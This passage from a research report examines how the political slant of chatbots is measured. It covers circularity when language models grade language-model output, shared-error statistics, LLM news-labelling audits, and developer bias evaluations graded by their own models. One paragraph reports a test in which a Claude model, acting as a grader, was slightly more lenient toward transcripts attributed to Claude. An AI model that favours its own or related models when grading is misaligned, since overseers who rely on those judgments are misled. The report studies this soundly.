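Anchor questions become less useful over time, though. Published questions can enter the training data of later models, and developers can train on them deliberately. The political issues they cover can also become dated. Debevc and colleagues note that the Political Compass statements seem to have had no substantial revision since 2001, although some of the issues no longer divide people as they did then. Researchers can keep some anchors private and replace a few at a time, as long as enough old questions remain to link each year's results to the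 next.

Researchers can also make scores comparable across years by running an old model on the new questionnaire. Suppose a release scored 0.2 on the 2025 questionnaire and its successor scores −0.3 on a revised questionnaire in 2026. If the old release scores −0.2 on the revised questionnaire, then 0.4 of the 0.5-point difference comes from the change in questionnaire and 0.1 from the change in model.

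This works only while the old release is still available. Grok 3, for example, is already unavailable. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) returned after a year to four models he had audited for bias in investment decisions. Providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service he used, and the fourth behaved differently under the same name. The notice periods he found ranged from none to six months.

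Open-weight models are more reliable for this purpose because researchers can store a copy and run it again years later. A panel of stored models from several developers could answer every new version of the questionnaire to keep the scale fixed. For models that only the provider can run, researchers would have to collect answers to the old and new questions while both releases are available, and some providers may not say in advance when that period will end.

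## When language models supply both the signal and the benchmark

Comparing models across prompts, releases and languages produces far more text than people can read, so researchers often have another language model score it. They then need a benchmark to check the scores against, and a language model may supply that too. The check is circular if the benchmark shares the measure's inputs or errors, and the two may then agree closely even though both are wrong.

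### Where the circularity comes from

The most obvious case is a language model scoring the slant of text that language models wrote. Kennedy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label the summaries written by all nine models in their study, including its own. If Gemini tends to treat some partisan phrasing as plain description, it will probably use that phrasing in its summaries and fail to label it as partisan.

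Models from other developers may have the same tendency, because they learn from much of the same public text and from one another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the training data included public information from the internet and synthetic data generated by other models.

Memorisation is another source of circularity. AllSides and similar organisations publish their ratings online, so a language model's training data probably includes many of them. If a researcher prompts the model to place well-known outlets on a left–right scale, close agreement with AllSides may only reflect memorised ratings. It would not show that the model can rate unfamiliar text, as it must to score a chatbot's answers.

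One way to test this is to use outlets whose ratings have recently changed, such as The Bulwark. A model trained before AllSides moved the site to Left may still output "Lean Right" when given the name, but rate the site differently when given its recent articles without the name.

An analyst fitting a joint model might use a language model's scores as the text indicator, combine them with citation data, and then check the resulting positions against ratings from the same language model. Part of the agreement would come from comparing the language model's scores with themselves.

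The last problem affects even measures that involve no model rater. Phrase-based measures use news articles or speeches to identify which phrases indicate slant, and language models now write some of that text. Suppose people use the phrase "worth noting" once per 10,000 words whatever their politics, and chatbots use it nine times. If chatbots write 20% of the text in left-leaning outlets and 5% in right-leaning ones, the phrase will appear 2.6 times per 10,000 words on the left and 1.4 times on the right. The measure will then count it as a left-leaning phrase, which will shift every chatbot's score to the left. Analysts can avoid this by calibrating on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but that text will lack the vocabulary of newer political disputes.

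### What shared errors do to a correlation

Let a score and a benchmark each equal the true position plus an error with a variance of 1. If the true positions have variance V and the two errors have covariance c, the correlation between the score and the benchmark is

(V + c) / (V + 1)

The table compares independent errors with errors that have a covariance of 0.6.

| Variance of true positions | Correlation if errors are independent | Correlation if errors have covariance 0.6 | Correlation of either measure with the truth |
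|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | undefined |

When the true positions vary little, most of the agreement between the two measures comes from the shared error. If the positions have a variance of 0.2, shared error accounts for 0.6 of the total covariance of 0.8, or three quarters. In the last row, all the actors have the same position, and the two measures still correlate at 0.60. This matters for chatbots because they may differ less from one another than news outlets do.

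A correlation is also unaffected by an error that is the same for every actor, so agreement between two raters is not evidence that chatbots as a group lean left.

Shared errors can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong estimate. Suppose true positions have variance 1, and citations and a language model's text scores each measure them with an independent error of variance 1. The joint estimate is the average of these two measurements. In the last column of the next table, the benchmark comes from the same language model, and the benchmark's errors have a covariance of 0.6 with those of the text scores.

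| Estimate | Correlation with the truth | With an independent benchmark | With a benchmark from the same language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The joint estimate is the most accurate, and the independent benchmark correctly ranks it first. The other benchmark ranks text alone first, so an analyst who relied on it would discard the citations and get a less accurate measure. The analyst can prevent this by using the language model for the text indicator and having people provide the benchmark.

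### How language models err when they rate news

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 26 models label about 1,000 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left (−3) to far right (+3). The models saw only each article's headline and first paragraph. The reference labels came from Ground News, a site that combines the ratings of AllSides, Ad Fontes and similar organisations.

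| Reference label | Articles labelled correctly | Average size of error, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 19.2% | 1.30 |
| Left | 42.4% | 1.00 |
| Center | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| Right | 25.5% | 1.60 |
| Far right | 2.0% | 1.88 |

On average, the models' labels were 0.26 points too far left, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They recognised far-left articles more than nine times as often as far-right ones. They were still not good at recognising far-left articles, compared with the 14% that random guessing among seven labels would get right.

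An article at +3 can only be labelled correctly or too far left, so an average error of 1.88 means that far-right articles received an average label of +1.12. By the same reasoning, far-left articles received an average label of −1.70. The models therefore compressed a six-point range into less than three points and shifted its midpoint about 0.3 points to the left.

A small shift can greatly change accuracy at the ends, because few labels reach them. If the labels follow a normal distribution with the same spread at both ends, an accuracy of 19% for far-left articles implies about 7% for far-right ones. The observed figure is 2%, so the shift probably explains much of the gap but not all of it.

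Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference labels. Sakhawat and colleagues note that these labels mostly describe outlets rather than the framing of individual articles. A far-right site's report on a storm may contain nothing political, and a model that labelled it "center" would be right about the text. This could explain low accuracy at both ends of the political spectrum, but it explains the difference between them only if far-right outlets publish more such reports than far-left ones.

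Sakhawat and colleagues also gave the models three political questionnaires. A model's economic position on the questionnaires was almost uncorrelated with its errors on economic news (0.065). Nearly all the models fell in the same quadrant of the Political Compass, so their positions varied little and a relation would have been hard to detect. Still, a researcher should not assume that a model with centrist questionnaire answers will be an unbiased rater.

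Kennedy and colleagues found a different pattern when their nine models labelled 12,000 articles with AllSides labels, split equally among left, center and right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48% correct, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its Cohen's kappa was only 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the models used "center" too often.

The commercial models other than DeepSeek largely agreed with one another, but none agreed closely with AllSides. This could be because the models share errors, or because they correctly recognised non-partisan articles that AllSides had labelled as partisan. People would have to read a sample of the disputed articles to tell which explanation is right.

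The same ambiguity affects the summaries that Gemini labelled. For all nine models, Gemini recognised summaries meant to lean left more often than those meant to lean right. The rates were 84.5% and 61.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 88.8% and 60.5% for GPT-5. Either the models write weaker right-leaning summaries, or Gemini is worse at recognising them, like the models in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit. A study with a single rater cannot separate these explanations.

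The two studies differ in their labels, the number of categories and how much of each article the models read. In one, the models shifted neutral articles to the left, while in the other, they shifted partisan articles to the centre. A correction based on one task may therefore worsen the results of another.

Earlier models disagreed more visibly. In *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) collected 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries and found that two versions of ChatGPT and two of Gemini placed the same articles in strikingly different positions. Newer models have replaced all four, but the finding illustrates how researchers can tell from disagreement that some of the scores must be wrong. Comparing models would not reveal an error they all share.

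### Evaluations that developers grade with their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and both used their own models as graders.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking graded answers from four OpenAI models, including itself. It looked for five kinds of bias:

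- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier models. On the 0-to-1 scale, the earlier models' worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so the improvement is at most about 0.04 points. A slight preference for GPT-5's style of answer could explain part of a difference that small.

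OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers written to illustrate OpenAI's standard of objectivity. Even those answers did not score zero, which suggests that the grader is strict. But OpenAI did not publish a figure for the grader's agreement with people or with other companies' models. The test therefore mainly shows how well answers meet OpenAI's standard, as OpenAI's own model applies it.

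The grader also makes one of the findings about direction harder to interpret. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may well behave this way, but a grader that detects liberal language more readily than conservative language would produce the same result.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports more about its grader. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican one. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or the two were similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

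| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude did not rank itself first, which is some evidence against strong favouritism. The scores also do not measure slant directly. Llama 4's 66% could mean that it helped Democrats more, helped Republicans more, or was inconsistent in both directions. The grader's choices between the two answers could show the direction, but the published scores use only the grader's third option.

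Anthropic also compared graders on answers to 250 prompts per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of judgments about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar test, human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. The models agreed with one another more often than people did, but shared mistakes would also produce high agreement. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the models agreed with people.

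The raw agreement percentages look high partly because the graders gave one verdict to most pairs. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a technical report on the same test, gives a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between the two Claude models. If the kappa of 0.55 refers to the same judgments as the 92%, two graders choosing at random at their usual rates would agree about 82% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and considers human agreement a better measure than the raw figures.

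The two graders' even-handedness scores for the models correlated at 0.86. If that correlation was computed across the six models tested, its 95% interval runs roughly from 0.16 to 0.98. With so few models, one unusual score, such as Llama 4's, can largely determine the correlation.

The graders also differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked, or when one side's case was noticeably more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The graders apply the same instructions with different priorities, so neither is simply wrong, and a human has to decide which priorities the test should have.

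Anthropic has also tested whether Claude favours its own work, though not on political text. Researchers showed it transcripts in which a model behaved unacceptably, and told it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the author was Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. The experiment measures the effect of the author's name, but a grader that shares the author's assumptions could be too lenient even without knowing who wrote the text.

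Models now score so close together that small grading errors matter more, and a technical change to the grading can reverse their order even if their answers stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic still used a Claude grader and reported three models within about a percentage point of one another. It had also changed how the test handles answers in unusual formats, which slightly altered the scores of earlier models.

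### Why researchers still use model raters

Kennedy and colleagues needed labels for about 36,000 summaries, since nine models each summarised 1,000 articles under four sets of instructions. Few research groups could pay people to read that much text, let alone repeat the work for each new model release. In a test of automated graders that did not concern political slant, RAND researchers found that the best one matched or outperformed a small pilot group of non-experts, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower.

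Language models' scores for human-written texts have often agreed well with expert judgments, at least for some concepts. A model rater with published instructions also lets other researchers repeat a study exactly, provided they can still run the same version of the model. Human panels change from one study to the next, and their members' politics affect the ratings.

A rating error distorts the chatbots' ranking only if it differs between chatbots, for instance because the rater is more lenient towards a familiar style.

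### Correcting and testing model raters

The most dependable remedy is to have people rate a random sample of the answers and use the sample to correct the model's scores. Statisticians have developed this idea under the name prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected average = model's average over all answers + average of (human score − model score) in the sample

Suppose a language model scores 10,000 answers from one chatbot, and the average score is −0.50. People rate 400 of these answers, and their scores are on average 0.20 higher than the model's for the same answers. Adding this difference to the model's average gives a corrected average of −0.30.

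The correction removes the model rater's average error, and the gain in precision depends on how strongly its scores correlate with human ratings. If human and model scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.82, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.032. The 400 human ratings alone would give 0.05, so adding the model's scores improves precision as much as adding about 600 human ratings. If the correlation is only 0.5, the average from this simple correction is no more precise than the average of the human ratings alone.

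Each chatbot needs its own sample of human ratings. If the rating model places chatbot A 0.5 points too far left and chatbot B 0.1 points too far left, correcting both by 0.3 leaves A 0.2 too far left and B 0.2 too far right. Two chatbots with the same slant would then appear 0.4 points apart. Comparing 20 chatbots with 400 ratings each would take 8,000 human ratings, and more if the rating model's errors also differ by language. The corrected scores still reflect how the people who gave those ratings see slant, so choosing them matters as much as in any survey.

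Researchers can also use raters from several developers. This helps with errors that are specific to one rater but not with errors they all share. If each rater's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a covariance of 0.6, the average of k raters has an error variance of

0.6 + 0.4/k

With three raters the error variance is 0.73, and adding more raters cannot reduce it below 0.6. Among chatbots whose true positions have a variance of 0.2, the correlation with the truth rises from 0.41 for one rater to 0.46 for three, and never exceeds 0.50. Two very large panels of such raters would agree almost perfectly with each other, but each panel's ratings would still correlate with the truth at no more than 0.50.

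Researchers can measure favouritism by having models from different developers grade their own and one another's answers. Suppose Claude rates its own answers 0.6 points above GPT's, and GPT rates its own answers 0.2 points above Claude's. If both favour themselves equally, the favouritism is 0.4 points and Claude's answers are 0.2 points better. *Skewed Score*, a framework published by the UK AI Security Institute, generalises this calculation. It models each score as a function of the grader's properties, such as whether the grader is human, and estimates the effects of these properties together with the main result. Even so, researchers cannot detect an error that all the models make unless some of the graders are human.

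Hiding outlet names prevents a rater from recalling an outlet's reputation. Removing and swapping names, as Dai and colleagues do, would also show how much the names affect a rater's ratings. Removing the name may not be enough if the text mentions the outlet's reporters or regular features, or if the article itself was in the rater's training data.

Researchers can avoid that last problem by using articles published after the rater's training data ended. Sakhawat and colleagues used articles from October to December 2025, and the newest models they tested came out that August. The models could not have memorised the articles, so their labels are a fair test of how they read new text. Kennedy and colleagues took their articles from a collection published in 2020, which the models may have seen. Even so, the best model labelled fewer than half correctly, so if the models remembered the labels,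 it did not help them much. Later models may be trained on today's new articles, so researchers have to keep collecting more, and a model may still recognise an established outlet's style.

Models trained to lean left or right, like Rozado's, provide answers whose direction is known in advance. A rater that cannot distinguish the left-leaning model's answers from the right-leaning model's is unfit for use, but this test is easy to pass because the two models are far apart. A harder test would mix their answers in known proportions, for example 45% left-leaning in one set and 55% in another, and check whether the rater orders the sets and estimates the gap between them correctly. People should choose and check the training texts for these models. If a language model selected the texts, how it classifies left and right would shape a test later used on it or a similar model.
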